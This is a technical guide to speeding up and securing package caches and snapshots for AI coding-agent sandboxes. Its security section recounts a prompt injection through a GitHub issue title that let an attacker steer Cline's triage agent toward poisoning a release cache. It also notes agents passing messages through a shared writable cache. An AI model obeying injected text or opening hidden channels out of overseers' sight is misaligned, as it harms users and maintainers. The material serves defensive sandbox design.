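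pnpm's benchmark gives a starting point for the timings, although it didn't use Docker. With a lockfile, its larger project took 8.59 seconds without a cache and 1.17 seconds with one. The warm and offline installs in this example would take longer than that, because pnpm has to copy the files from a separate mount. If half of the 1.17 seconds went on linking files and copying takes three times as long, as in Hallie's test, each would take about 2.3 seconds. Both of those figures are assumptions. On this estimate, the cache saves about six seconds for each sandbox, or ten minutes of installing for every hundred sandboxes.

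pnpm's *Store & Lockfile Settings* gives two conditions for a read-only store. The store must already contain everything the install needs, including the finished build of any package whose install script the project allows. The example uses `pnpm install` rather than `pnpm fetch` to fill the store for this reason, since `pnpm fetch` doesn't run install scripts. Also, no other program may change the store during the install. If one does, pnpm can stop with the message "database disk image is malformed", which sounds like a disk fault. An operator can avoid this by filling a new folder for each update and mounting it only in sandboxes that start afterwards.

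A Python project can use a plain folder of wheels instead:

```
pip wheel -r requirements.txt -w /srv/wheels
pip install --no-index --find-links /wheels -r requirements.txt
```

The operator runs the first command in advance, in a sandbox with network access. The sandbox is needed because the command may build packages, which can run their code. This sandbox should have the same Python version and type of system as the agent's. The agent's sandbox runs the second command with `/srv/wheels` mounted read-only at `/wheels`. uv accepts the same two install options, though according to Astral's *Caching*, it caches the files in such a folder by name. If the operator rebuilds a wheel under the same name, uv may miss the change.

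### When the sandbox can't write to the cache

Package managers normally keep their caches in folders under the user's home folder, such as `~/.npm`, `~/.cache/pip` or `~/.cache/uv`. By default, Claude Code's process sandbox lets commands write only to the working folder, so an install can fail even when the registry is on the allowlist. The error is often "Read-only file system" on Linux and usually "Operation not permitted" on macOS. pip may instead print a warning, ignore its cache and download everything, so the operator notices only a slow install.

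An agent may mistake an error caused by a cache setting for a problem with the package. In Claude Code, it can ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. If the user approves, any malicious code that the install runs will have the user's full permissions.

A safer remedy is to move the cache to a folder that the sandbox can write to. The environment variables `npm_config_cache`, `PIP_CACHE_DIR` and `UV_CACHE_DIR` set the location for npm, pip and uv. A folder inside the workspace works well because it is normally on the same file system as the project, so uv can still link files. However, other projects don't benefit from that cache, and the programmer has to tell Git to ignore the folder. uv's `--no-cache` option also avoids the home folder, but each command uses a temporary cache that later commands can't reuse.

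pnpm handles this case automatically. If it can create hard links only inside the project, it puts its store in `node_modules/.pnpm-store`, and its documentation gives agent sandboxes as an example. The install then works, but the store starts empty in each new project, and an agent that deletes `node_modules` to get a clean install deletes the store too. pnpm also needs a place for its lock files, normally `/tmp` on Linux and macOS. If the sandbox blocks that folder, the operator can choose another with `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR`.

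### When two installs collide

Most package managers let several installs share a cache on one machine. Several uv commands can read and write uv's cache at once, and uv locks the environment it is installing into so that two commands can't change it at the same time. Before clearing the cache, uv waits up to five minutes by default for running commands to finish. The `--force` option skips this wait, so it is unsuitable for a scheduled clean-up job that runs while agents are working.

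These protections work only if the processes can see each other's locks. pnpm keeps some of its locks outside the store, and two containers that share a store normally have separate `/tmp` folders. pnpm's documentation warns that its processes wait for each other only when they share the lock folder.

It isn't clear how often this causes trouble. Depot's *How to use cache mounts to speed up Docker builds*, from a company that sells a build service, says pnpm is safe for simultaneous builds because it doesn't need locks. That no longer matches pnpm's own description, but one of pnpm's example Dockerfiles still lets two build steps use the same store in `shared` mode. Operators can reasonably start with `shared` and switch to `locked` if they see errors, though installs will then wait for each other.

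Sharing a store between machines needs more care because pnpm records the store's contents in an SQLite database, whose locks work only between processes on a single machine. Since version 12.13.0, pnpm can keep these records in a separate file for each package instead, with the setting `storeIndexFormat: files`. After switching, pnpm downloads packages again because it doesn't carry over the old records. MicroVMs on one host may also need this setting if they write to a shared folder, since each has its own kernel and locks set in one may not apply in the others.

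### When the package manager still contacts the registry

An offline install can fail even if every package it needs is in the cache. If `package.json` allows a range of versions and there is no lockfile, the package manager has to find out which versions exist. It may have cached this information, but the cached copy can expire. uv, for example, follows the expiry times in the registry's responses and contacts the registry again after they pass, unless the user passes `--offline`.

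When the sandbox has a network connection, the install succeeds but is slower than it should be. In pnpm's benchmark, adding a lockfile to a project that already had a cache nearly halved npm's install time. npm's `--prefer-offline` option reduces checks with the registry by accepting expired cached information, but it still downloads anything that is missing.

A lockfile solves the problem for packages that the project already uses. If the lockfile satisfies `package.json`, pnpm skips choosing versions. This doesn't help when an agent needs to add a new package, such as one for spreadsheets. With `--frozen-lockfile`, pnpm won't update the lockfile. Without that option, an offline install can work only if the cache already holds both the package and the information about its versions. An operator could stock the cache with packages that agents often add, but an agent will sometimes need one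 that nobody predicted.

Interrupted downloads can cause a similar failure. Astral explains that a cache entry can become invalid if something interrupts uv while it is refreshing the entry. uv normally downloads the entry again, but in offline mode the entry is unavailable until uv can reconnect. Running the offline install once in a test sandbox with the network off is a simple check for missing or invalid entries before agents start work.

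### Why InfraDev saved more disk space than time

A shared cache can save a lot of storage without making builds much faster. In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to reimplement 36 real changes to software that trains and runs large AI models. Each task needs its own large set of dependencies. The 19 tasks from Megatron-LM, a training system, span only five months but use six versions of Transformer Engine, one of its libraries. With Docker's layer cache, each version change makes Docker rerun the dependency steps that follow.

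The researchers therefore let the tasks reuse each package separately. They put only common components, such as Python and NVIDIA's GPU software, in a few base images. They then used uv to install each task's packages on a volume that all the containers share. Tasks whose locked dependencies have the same hash use the same installed environment. For a new combination, uv hard-links any packages already in its cache. The containers also share one folder of AI models and datasets, so each model or dataset needs to be downloaded only once.

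This reduced storage for the Megatron-LM tasks by 57%, from 80.7 to 34.8 GB, compared with building a separate Docker image for each task. For the ten tasks from vLLM, a system for running models, storage fell by 52%, from 206.0 to 98.8 GB. Build time fell by only 14% for Megatron-LM and 13% for vLLM. Deng and colleagues didn't report these figures for the remaining seven tasks, which come from a third project.

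Storage savings grew as more tasks shared the packages. For Megatron-LM, they rose from 17% with two tasks to 57% with all 19. An operator with only a few sandboxes, or with projects that have little in common, should expect smaller savings.

The paper doesn't show how long each part of a build took, so the reasons for the small time saving are uncertain. As a rough estimate using Amdahl's law, if sharing the cache made some steps ten times faster, left the rest unchanged, and cut total build time by 14%, the faster steps made up only about 16% of the original build time.

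Compiling may account for some of the remaining time. GPU software often contains a lot of native code, and each task starts from a different version of the project. A package cache can't avoid compiling code that has changed. It also can't speed up the first install of each package version, so at least six of the Megatron-LM builds had to download or compile Transformer Engine.

Writing fewer files probably saved little time. The Megatron-LM environments took up 45.9 GB less in total, or about 2.4 GB per task. Writing that much would take about five seconds at 500 MB per second, an assumed but ordinary disk speed. Downloads could have taken longer, but a research group's servers may have a fast connection. The shared models and datasets may also have reduced storage without affecting build time, because the tests download these files after the build has finished.

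Astral's advice for automated build servers also suggests that compiled packages are the most valuable part of a cache. Astral has found that downloading ready-made wheels again is often faster than saving and restoring them between jobs, but that wheels uv built from source are usually worth keeping. The command `uv cache prune --ci` deletes the ready-made wheels. This advice suits sandboxes that fetch their cache over a network. If the cache is already on the same machine, mounting it avoids the transfer, so the operator has less reason to delete anything.

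Fu and colleagues got a much larger speed-up by reusing a complete image. Their agents often revised only the script that ran the tests, without changing the Dockerfile. At first, the system discarded the image after every attempt. When the researchers kept it until the Dockerfile changed, these attempts became five times faster, because Docker no longer had to install or compile anything.

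## Starting from prebuilt environments and snapshots

Even with a full package cache, each new sandbox has to write the project's packages to disk again, and it may have to build some of them. An operator can avoid this work by installing everything once, saving the result and starting every sandbox from the saved copy. There are four common kinds of saved copy:

| Saved copy | What it keeps | What each new sandbox still has to do |
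|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt image | System files, tools and packages | Start its programs and load the packages |
| Packed environment | The project's packages and sometimes its code | Unpack the archive, then start programs and load packages |
| Disk snapshot | All files on the disk of a sandbox that someone has already set up | Start its programs and services again |
| Memory snapshot | The same files, plus running programs and loaded packages | Reconnect to other machines |

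All of these copies go stale. They contain the package versions the operator installed, so a later security fix or lockfile change doesn't reach a sandbox until someone rebuilds the copy or the sandbox runs another install. A memory snapshot also preserves old versions of the programs that were running when it was taken.

### Prebuilt images

An image saves much less time if the host has to download it first. Sivaraman and colleagues timed a sandbox whose image contained pandas, PyTorch and NLTK but was not yet on the host. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the sandbox took 17.4 seconds to get ready. Downloading and extracting the layer with the three packages took 15.0 seconds, and starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1 seconds.

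*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents. The host fetches each part of an image from shared storage when a sandbox needs it, which avoids copying whole images to every machine. The sandboxes also mount the agent's software and the grading tools read-only, so the task images don't have to include them.

Storage becomes a problem when each task has its own image. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* mentions a collection of thousands of tasks that needs up to 6 TB. The paper's agents start from one general image of about 1.1 GB and install what they need as they work. This saves space, but the installs take time and need a network connection or a local cache.

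An operator can also arrange separate images to share more layers. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real bugs in Python projects. Each original image for the web framework Django contained its own copy of the project's Git history. Epoch AI moved the history to a lower layer that many images share, which cut the top layer of one image from 330 to 40 MB. This and similar changes reduced the total size of the images for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, from 189 to 30 GiB.

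For a benchmark, old packages can be an advantage. Epoch AI points out that most SWE-bench Dockerfiles don't fix exact package versions, so two people who build from the same Dockerfile at different times may get different software. If they download the same prebuilt image, they test agents under the same conditions.

### Packed environments

In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced container images with much smaller archives. For each task, they installed the packages in a Python virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's packages but links to a Python installation elsewhere. They packed the environment and the project's code into compressed archives. Because the archives leave out the operating system and Python, a typical environment takes up about 100 MB.

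To start a task, the system creates a separate namespace for the file tree and puts the task's files in a private folder. It then uses `chroot`, a Linux command that makes this folder the top of the file tree for the programs inside. The virtual environment has to be at the path where the researchers built it, because some of its files contain that path.

In training runs with 128 sandboxes at once, average preparation time fell from about 90 seconds with Docker to about 23 seconds. Storage for SWE-bench Verified fell from 605 GB to 89 GB.

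The two systems ran on different servers, which may explain some of the 67-second difference. The Docker containers ran on a server with 32 processor cores and a 2 TB solid-state disk. MiniSandbox ran on the training machine, which had 184 cores and an 800 GB disk, though the researchers limited MiniSandbox to 32 cores. They attribute the time difference to container setup, but they don't break down Docker's 90 seconds.

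MiniSandbox's speed advantage also depended on how many sandboxes shared a machine. With 64 sandboxes on one machine, preparation took 11 seconds in MiniSandbox and 67 in Docker. With 256, preparation took 116 seconds in MiniSandbox and 124 in Docker, and a complete attempt at a task took longer in MiniSandbox (551 seconds against 431). Spreading the 256 sandboxes over two machines reduced MiniSandbox's preparation time to 21 seconds. An operator who unpacks archives on a crowded server could lose most of the time saved.

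The storage saving looks smaller next to Epoch AI's results. Epoch AI measured the original SWE-bench Verified images at 189 GiB (203 GB), about a third of Yuan and colleagues' baseline. After it rearranged the images' layers, they took up 32 GB, less than the 89 GB of packed environments. The measurements may differ in whether they count compressed files or count shared layers more than once. Even so, for an operator who already has images, rearranging their layers is worth trying before replacing them.

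Packed environments also suit fewer projects, because they don't include system packages. Yuan and colleagues kept only the roughly 20,000 of SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks that worked with the default install commands.

The isolation is weaker too. Sandboxes in this system share the host's kernel, as containers do, but according to the paper their boundary is lighter than a full container's and less suitable for running malicious code. The paper also lists `/root`, the administrator's home folder, among the host folders mounted inside each sandbox, which could expose any credentials stored there. An operator can save the same preparation time more safely by unpacking the archives inside a container or microVM.

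### Disk and memory snapshots

A disk snapshot is often easier to make than an image, because the operator can set up a sandbox by hand or with a script and then save it. According to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, a sandbox that starts from a disk snapshot has to boot again, which takes several seconds, and someone has to restart any database or web server that was running. The first few sandboxes start more slowly because no machine has a local copy of the snapshot yet.

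When a sandbox resumes from a memory snapshot, its programs continue from where they stopped. E2B estimates that resuming takes about one second and pausing a sandbox to save it takes about four seconds per GiB of memory, so a sandbox with 8 GiB would take about half a minute to pause. CodeSandbox, another service built on Firecracker, gives start times of 1–2 seconds from a memory snapshot, 5–20 seconds from a disk snapshot and 20–60 seconds from its archive.

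When a snapshot saves only files, recovering the state of the running programs can take far longer than a reboot. Some harnesses save a sandbox during a task so that the agent can return to an earlier point after a failed attempt. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured a method that saves only files and then repeats the agent's earlier actions. Each return took 14.2 seconds. Copying files took just 4% of that time, and restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating its actions took the rest. Memory snapshots avoid that work, but the agent has to wait while the system takes them, for 0.84 seconds on one product and 1.07 seconds on another.

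Even a memory snapshot may not bring back every service. *Snapshots*, from the sandbox provider Modal, warns that background processes started by a separate command aren't restored properly. If an agent starts a database from the shell, the database may be missing from the new sandbox. Modal also closes network connections when it takes a memory snapshot, and it can restore the snapshot only on the same type of machine, which sometimes causes a delay. It keeps memory snapshots for 7 days and disk snapshots for 30 by default.

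Modal's disk snapshots store only the files that differ from the base image, so they take up little space. They leave out mounted volumes, so an operator who keeps packages on a volume has to preserve it separately. Modal can also save a single folder and mount it in a sandbox that is already running. An operator can then update the base image without rebuilding the project's folder.

Sandboxes started from the same memory snapshot can also share values that should be unique. AWS's *Working with snapshots* explains that if a program generates an ID, a secret or a random number seed before the snapshot, every copy gets the same one. Two sandboxes could then generate identical keys, and an attacker who controls one could work out the other's. AWS recommends creating such values after each sandbox starts and getting random numbers from the operating system. It also supplies a snapshot-safe version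 of the OpenSSL encryption library.

### Saved environments in Codex and Claude Code

Codex cloud checks out the project's default branch, runs the setup script and saves the container's state for up to 12 hours, according to OpenAI. When a new task reuses the container, Codex switches to that task's branch and runs the maintenance script, if there is one.

Codex discards the saved state if someone changes the setup script, the maintenance script, the environment variables or the secrets. Users can also reset it by hand. A programmer who starts one task every morning gets little benefit, because the previous day's state has usually expired.

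On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its saved state. One person's task can therefore spare a colleague the setup, but a reset makes everyone wait for setup to run again, and tampering with the saved state would affect them all.

In September 2025, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that caching containers had cut the median completion time for new tasks and follow-ups by 90%. This almost certainly refers to start-up time, because an August 2025 entry in OpenAI's Codex changelog (OpenAI, 2026) gives the same 90% reduction for starting tasks, with the median falling from 48 to 5 seconds. If saving 43 seconds had cut the whole task by 90%, the typical task would have lasted only about 48 seconds, including start-up. In an eight-minute task, the same saving would be 9%.

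Some projects may benefit less. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that setup often took 13 minutes or longer. Tasks that changed only a few lines still took 15 minutes after OpenAI introduced the cache, and the user couldn't tell which parts of the setup were cached. Anyone with a slow setup can check whether the cache helps by running two small tasks in a row and comparing how long each takes to start.

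In Claude Code cloud, Anthropic takes a disk snapshot after the setup script finishes, and later sessions start from it without running the script again. The snapshot expires after roughly seven days. Anthropic also rebuilds it if someone changes the setup script or the list of allowed network hosts.

The snapshot keeps installed packages and downloaded Docker images but no running programs. If a project's tests need a PostgreSQL database, the agent has to run `service postgresql start` in every session. The user can automate this with a SessionStart hook, which runs whenever a session starts or resumes.

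Anthropic saves the snapshot only if the setup script finishes within about five minutes. It suggests running independent installs in parallel and moving very long downloads to a hook that runs them in the background. If the script ends with an error, the session doesn't start, so the script should continue when an optional install fails.

Neither company lists a lockfile change among the events that trigger a rebuild. If the programmer with the web shop accepts the agent's new spreadsheet package, the saved copy still lacks it. In Codex, the maintenance script can add it when a task reuses the container.

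For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends putting project installs such as `npm install` in a SessionStart hook. The install takes little time when nothing has changed. In pnpm's benchmark, npm took 1.45 seconds when all the packages were already present.

Keeping saved environments for seven days, as Anthropic does, avoids more setup runs than OpenAI's 12 hours, but it also leaves old packages in use for longer. An operator of a similar system can avoid part of this trade-off by naming each saved environment after a hash of its lockfile and setup script, so that a change to either produces a new environment immediately. Saved environments still need an expiry date to pick up security fixes in system packages, which the lockfile doesn't cover.

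### Choosing between a large and a small snapshot

A memory snapshot with many packages suits more programs, but it takes longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues built Readie, published in November 2026, to balance the two. It runs Python programs in gVisor containers and estimates how long each program would take to start from a given snapshot:

start-up time = *t* + *α* × *M* + *R*

Here *t* is the fixed time to create a sandbox, *α* is the time to restore each megabyte, and *M* is the memory that the snapshot's packages occupy. *R* is the time to load packages the program uses but the snapshot lacks. The researchers restored 50 different snapshots five times each and found that *t* was 0.32 seconds and *α* was 0.0031 seconds per megabyte.

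Suppose a snapshot holds four common data science packages in 32 MB of memory. By the formula, restoring it takes 0.32 + 0.0031 × 32, or about 0.42 seconds. If it also held PyTorch and other packages, for a total of 600 MB, restoring it would take 0.32 + 0.0031 × 600, or about 2.18 seconds.

A program that uses only the four common packages starts 1.76 seconds sooner from the small snapshot. If it also needs the charting package seaborn, which takes 0.3 seconds to load, the small snapshot is still faster, with a total of 0.72 seconds. But a program that needs PyTorch should start from the large snapshot. In one of the paper's examples, loading PyTorch from disk takes 14.8 seconds, which would bring the total for the small snapshot to 15.2 seconds.

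If the operator could keep only one of these snapshots, the large one would be faster on average once more than about 12% of programs needed PyTorch (1.76 ÷ 14.8). Readie keeps several and picks the fastest for each program. The 14.8 seconds is a slow case because the researchers cleared the operating system's file cache before timing each package. Small snapshots would do better on a busy server that has recently read the same files.

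Choosing a snapshot by how many of a program's packages it contains works poorly. The paper describes a program that needs five packages, including PyTorch. Starting from a snapshot with PyTorch but none of the other four would take 14.5 seconds in total, compared with 15.2 seconds from a snapshot with the other four but not PyTorch.

Readie decides which snapshots to build by analysing 15,299 earlier programs. From the snapshots that still fit on the disk, it repeatedly adds the one that would save those programs the most start-up time, until no further snapshot fits or helps. Finding the best combination would take far too long, but this method chose 33 snapshots in 139 seconds.

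The researchers then compared four methods on 1,535 other programs, the same ones as in their test of installs, with 15 GB of storage for each method:

| Method | Total start-up | Average start-up | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages in an empty sandbox | 7.31 h | 17.1 s | 9.85 h |
| One large image | 2.07 h | 4.9 s | 4.73 h |
| An exact snapshot for every set of packages | 0.98 h | 2.3 s | 3.88 h |
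| Readie's 33 shared snapshots | 0.33 h | 0.8 s | 2.96 h |

Switching from an empty sandbox to an ordinary image gave three-quarters of the total saving in start-up time. Operators should therefore build an image first and consider memory snapshots only if a few seconds per start still matter.

Exact snapshots did worse than Readie because of the storage limit. Covering all the test programs would take 1,308 snapshots and 279 GB, so most starts had to fetch one from remote storage at 100 MB per second. When the researchers kept every exact snapshot on the host, total start-up time fell to 0.23 hours, compared with 0.22 hours for Readie with a 20 GB limit. Readie's advantage is that it needs much less storage, so an operator with a large local disk or faster remote storage would gain less from it.

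Readie also slows down when new programs differ from the ones its snapshots were chosen for. On 832 programs written by a different agent, average start-up time rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds. One program in twenty took more than 7.07 seconds, up from 1.57. Readie was still faster than the other three methods, but the operator would need to choose new snapshots as agents start writing different programs. The snapshots also depend on an exact set of system files, so updating the base image means rebuilding every snapshot.

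Shared snapshots can occasionally change how a program behaves, because some Python packages alter other packages when they load. If a snapshot contains one of these, the alteration affects every program that starts from it, even those that never use the package. The researchers suggest leaving such packages out of snapshots and loading them only on request.

### From faster starts to faster runs

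Readie made start-up 9.1 times faster, but the whole job only 1.3 times faster, when Sivaraman and colleagues replayed agents' recorded commands from 1,084 data analysis tasks. Start-up had taken 1.23 of the original 4.40 hours, and Readie cut it to 0.14 hours. The rest of the time was spent running the agents' code, so the job still took 3.35 hours. Even with instant start-up, it would have taken about 3.17 hours.

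The original sandboxes already had each benchmark's packages installed, so Readie could save only the time needed to start the sandboxes and load the packages, which was less than four seconds per task.

The replay also left out the time the model took to generate its commands. If that time had been 4.40 hours, the total would have fallen from 8.80 to 7.75 hours, making the job only 1.14 times faster.

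### Preparing sandboxes while the model works

An operator can also hide the start-up delay by starting a sandbox before the agent asks for it. *SpecBox* describes a system for agents that use many tools, each with its own sandbox. Most of the 32 sandboxes the researchers timed took 2–4 seconds to start, and the slowest took about 20. SpecBox uses the model's partial output to predict which tool it will call, and starts that tool's sandbox while the model is still writing. It also uses past sessions to predict which tool the model will call after that.

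Together with reusing earlier results and moving large files more efficiently, this made the slowest 1% of requests up to 2.9 times faster than starting sandboxes on demand. Peak memory use was 45.9% lower than when every sandbox was kept running. Wrong predictions waste memory and processor time. A coding agent that keeps one sandbox for the whole session would benefit less, since it rarely starts another.

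Sandboxes that are already running can share a server's processors and memory while their agents wait for the model. *TideSand* moves a waiting sandbox's memory to disk and restores it before the next command. If the server is busy, TideSand delays the command until enough resources are free for it to run at normal speed. Otherwise, competition from other sandboxes would distort the result when an agent measures how fast a program runs. In tests, TideSand completed tasks at 3.8 to 10 times the rate of a system that reserved a fixed share of the server for each sandbox.

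## Keeping a shared cache from spreading malicious code

An attacker who alters a package in a shared cache can run code in every sandbox that later installs it. This attack, called cache poisoning, can spread malicious code between sandboxes that are otherwise well isolated.

### Who can safely write to a cache

Suppose one agent is repairing a public website and another is working on payroll software, in separate microVMs on the same server. Both can read and write the same package folder on the host. The website agent installs a malicious package, whose code alters a popular date library in that folder. When the payroll agent installs the library and runs its tests, the altered code can read the payroll software and use any credentials in that microVM. The attacker didn't have to break through either microVM's isolation, because the payroll agent's own package manager fetched the altered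 code from the shared folder.

A program that can write to a cache can gain the same access as any sandbox that installs from it, so an operator has to trust a cache's writers at least as much as its readers. For example, agents can read from a cache filled by the company's release job, but they shouldn't write to a cache that the release job reads.

If every sandbox can both read and write a shared cache, the operator has to trust them all equally. They form a trust group, in which harm to one sandbox may spread to the rest. pnpm describes its store as something that only mutually trusted users, jobs and processes should share. A trust group can also span several caches. If sandbox A writes to a cache that B reads, and B writes to another cache that C reads, malicious code can get from A to C.

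A shared cache can also leak confidential data, because anything that can read the cache can copy its contents. A cache that less trusted sandboxes can read shouldn't hold tokens or a company's private packages.

Agents in different sandboxes can also use a writable cache to exchange messages without altering any package, as OpenAI's agents did in Artifactory. Checking packages wouldn't stop this, since a message can be in a file that no package manager opens.

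### How an edit in one project reaches others

Malicious code can sometimes alter a cache without permission to write to the cache folder. If a file in a project is hard-linked to the package manager's store, changing the file in the project also changes it in the store.

Suppose a programmer on Linux has installed two projects with pnpm and lets an agent work on one of them in a process sandbox. The sandbox can write to the workspace but not to the home folder, where the pnpm store is. The kernel enforces this limit by path, but the workspace, the store and the second project share the same library files. A malicious package that changes one of these files through its workspace path therefore changes it in all three places. The altered code runs the next time the programmer starts the second project, possibly outside any sandbox.

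The programmer can prevent this by setting pnpm's `packageImportMethod` to `clone`, or to `copy` on ext4, and then reinstalling the packages. pnpm already avoids hard links for packages that an install script or a patch will change. For uv on ext4, the equivalent setting is `UV_LINK_MODE=copy`.

In a container, mounting the store separately and read-only avoids the problem, because pnpm then copies the files instead of linking them. Putting the store and the projects in one writable folder to speed up linking removes this protection, so it is safe only within a trust group.

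### What a hash check covers

A lockfile normally records a hash only for each package's compressed archive, not for the files unpacked from it. If someone later alters one of those files, the archive's hash still matches.

Package managers differ in what they check after the download. npm caches package archives and checks an archive's hash again when reading it from the cache. An altered archive then fails to match the lockfile, unless the attacker can change the lockfile too.

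pnpm's check of modified files relies on hashes that it records in the store's index. An attacker who can write to the store can therefore replace both a file and its hash. pnpm therefore describes the check as a way to detect accidental damage, and warns that it doesn't make a store safe if untrusted users can write to it.

uv checks any hashes in a requirements file unless the user turns this off, according to Astral. For the unpacked files in uv's cache, Astral describes no later check and warns only that changing the cache directly is never safe. An operator should assume that uv will install whatever its cache contains.

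Packages that the operator has compiled are harder to check, because the registry has no hash for them. The operator can record a hash after the build and keep it somewhere the sandboxes can't write. If the hash matches later, the file hasn't changed since the build, but malicious code could have altered it during the build.

Mounting the cache read-only is simpler than checking it repeatedly. It prevents changes to compiled packages as well as downloaded ones, and adds no checking time to installs.

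### GitHub's rules for build caches

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs on a project's code, has to apply the writer-and-reader rule to jobs that strangers can start. A job often runs on a fresh machine, but it can save a folder, such as npm's cache, for later jobs to restore. GitHub's *cache action usage* gives rules that depend on the branch and on the event that started the job:

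| Job | Caches it can restore | Who can restore the caches it saves |
|---|---|---|
| After a push to the default branch | The default branch's | Jobs on every branch |
| After a push to another branch | That branch's and the default branch's | Later jobs on that branch, and pull requests from or into it |
| For a pull request (a proposed change) | Its own, the base branch's and the default branch's | Later runs for the same pull request |
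| On the default branch, after an event that outsiders can trigger | The default branch's | Nobody, because it can't save any there |

The caches on the default branch, usually called `main`, have the most readers, so GitHub limits who can write to them. A stranger's pull request can use those caches to run quickly, but anything it saves affects only that pull request. Since anyone who can open a pull request can read the base branch's caches, GitHub advises against storing secrets in them.

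GitHub added the restriction in the last row in June 2026. Until then, a job running on the default branch could write to that branch's caches even if a stranger had started the job by opening an issue. This gap had exposed two projects to attack earlier that year.

Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that in December 2025 Cline set up an agent with a shell to sort incoming GitHub issues. An attacker could control the agent through an issue's title. The agent's job had read-only access to the code, but because it ran on the default branch, it shared caches with the nightly release job. GitHub doesn't let jobs change an existing cache, but it deletes old ones when a project exceeds its storage limit. An attacker could therefore fill the storage to force out the real cache, then save a poisoned one in its place. The release job would then run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing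 credentials.

A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until the researcher published it on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool with an added install script, which did little harm because it installed a legitimate open-source program. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

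The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, was much more serious. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes on 11 May 2026. The attacker used a badly configured job for pull requests to poison a cache, then took a publishing token from the release job's memory. The poisoned cache was the project's pnpm store, according to Carta's *TanStack Compromised* (2026). The malicious versions carried TanStack's genuine publishing identity and contained credential-stealing code.

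GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced the new restriction about six weeks later. The restriction would have blocked the cache-poisoning step in both attacks. Its drawback is small, since the affected jobs can still restore caches. They can no longer save their own, so a project needs a trusted job, such as one that runs after each push, to keep the caches up to date.

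Under the new rules, scheduled jobs can still write to the default branch's caches. If Cline's agent had sorted issues nightly instead of whenever someone opened one, it would keep that access while reading the same text from strangers. A project that uses agents this way has to keep them away from the release job's caches itself.

### Safer ways to share packages

An operator can follow the writer-and-reader rule in several ways, with different effects on speed:

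| Arrangement | What a compromised sandbox can alter | Effect on installs |
|---|---|---|
| Private cache for each sandbox | Its own packages | The first install downloads everything |
| Read-only cache filled by a trusted job | Its own installed copies | Fast for packages in the cache |
| Read-only base with a private writable layer | Its own layer | Fast for packages in the base, and for new ones after the first download |
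| Separate cache for each trust group | The whole group's packages | Fast once any member has installed a package |
| Registry mirror | Its own copies, if the mirror refuses uploads | Faster downloads, but each sandbox still unpacks |

A private cache may slow installs less than an operator expects. In pnpm's benchmark of a large project with a lockfile, starting with an empty cache added about 7.4 seconds, or 1.5% of an eight-minute task. With npm, it added 14.7 seconds, or about 3%. The delay matters more when sandboxes last only a minute or the operator has a slow connection.

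A read-only cache avoids most of that delay, but its safety depends on the job that fills it. This job should take its list of packages from the human-reviewed lockfile on the default branch, not from agents' requests. It should also avoid running the packages' code, because one package's install script could alter others in the cache. `pnpm fetch` therefore suits this job, except for packages that need compiling. The operator should approve as few of these as possible and run the job in its own sandbox.

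Agents that often add packages may need somewhere to save them. OverlayFS can put an empty writable layer over the read-only cache, as Docker does with an image. When the agent working on the web shop installs its spreadsheet package, the files go into that layer and disappear with the sandbox. The operator mustn't copy the layer back into the shared base, because that would give the agent delayed write access to everyone's packages. If several agents need the same package, the trusted job can download it from the registry instead.

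A trust group should contain only sandboxes that work for the same people with similar credentials. A research group might accept this for a shared volume like InfraDev's. In Codex, colleagues who share a saved environment are in one group. A release job should have its own group or run without a cache, as Cline's now does, because an extra half-minute usually doesn't matter for a nightly release.

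With a registry mirror, sandboxes request archives over the network and can't edit the mirror's copies. Each sandbox can also check the archives it receives against its lockfile. A mirror would probably save no more time than npm's own cache, which also holds archives. A mirror that recompresses archives will cause hash mismatches, because pnpm normally records the hash of the compressed file. Since version 12.15.0, pnpm can record a hash of the uncompressed archive instead.

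### Packages that are malicious when they arrive

If the trusted job downloads a malicious package, a read-only cache delivers it to every sandbox. The cache also keeps supplying the package after the registry has deleted it. Operators should regularly compare their caches with a public list of malicious packages, such as the one in the OSV database, and build a new cache if they find a match.

Package managers now include some protection against installing such packages in the first place:

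| Protection | npm 12 | pnpm 12 | What it can break or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block dependencies' install scripts | On | On | Packages that compile code or download files during installation |
| Block packages from Git or web addresses | On | On, except for packages the project lists itself | Projects that depend on unpublished versions |
| Wait before accepting a new release | Off | One day | Urgent fixes |

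npm and pnpm respond differently to a script that nobody has approved. npm skips it and lists the package at the end of the install. An agent may overlook the list until a test fails. With pnpm, the install fails until someone allows or refuses the script, as pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains. This interrupts the agent sooner but makes the cause clearer.

npm records approvals in `package.json`, according to GitHub. Agents routinely edit that file, so a prompt injection could get an agent to approve a malicious package's script. Anyone reviewing the agent's work should check for new approvals as well as new packages.

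GitHub warned in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) that a package from a Git repository could include a settings file that made npm run a program chosen by an attacker, even with install scripts turned off. GitHub confirms in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that npm 12 refuses packages from Git repositories by default.

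These limits protect the job that fills a cache more than they protect an agent, because the job can download a package without loading it, while an agent's tests soon run the package's code.

### Pinning versions and waiting for new ones

A project that pins a version keeps using it until someone changes the lockfile. Attackers who take over a library usually publish a new version, which the project won't install automatically. The project also misses security fixes until someone updates the lockfile.

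An agent can accidentally undo a pin, because an ordinary install may update the lockfile. According to pnpm, by default it doesn't update the lockfile on automated build servers, but it can elsewhere. An operator whose sandboxes don't count as build servers has to turn on `frozenLockfile`, at least for the first install of a session.

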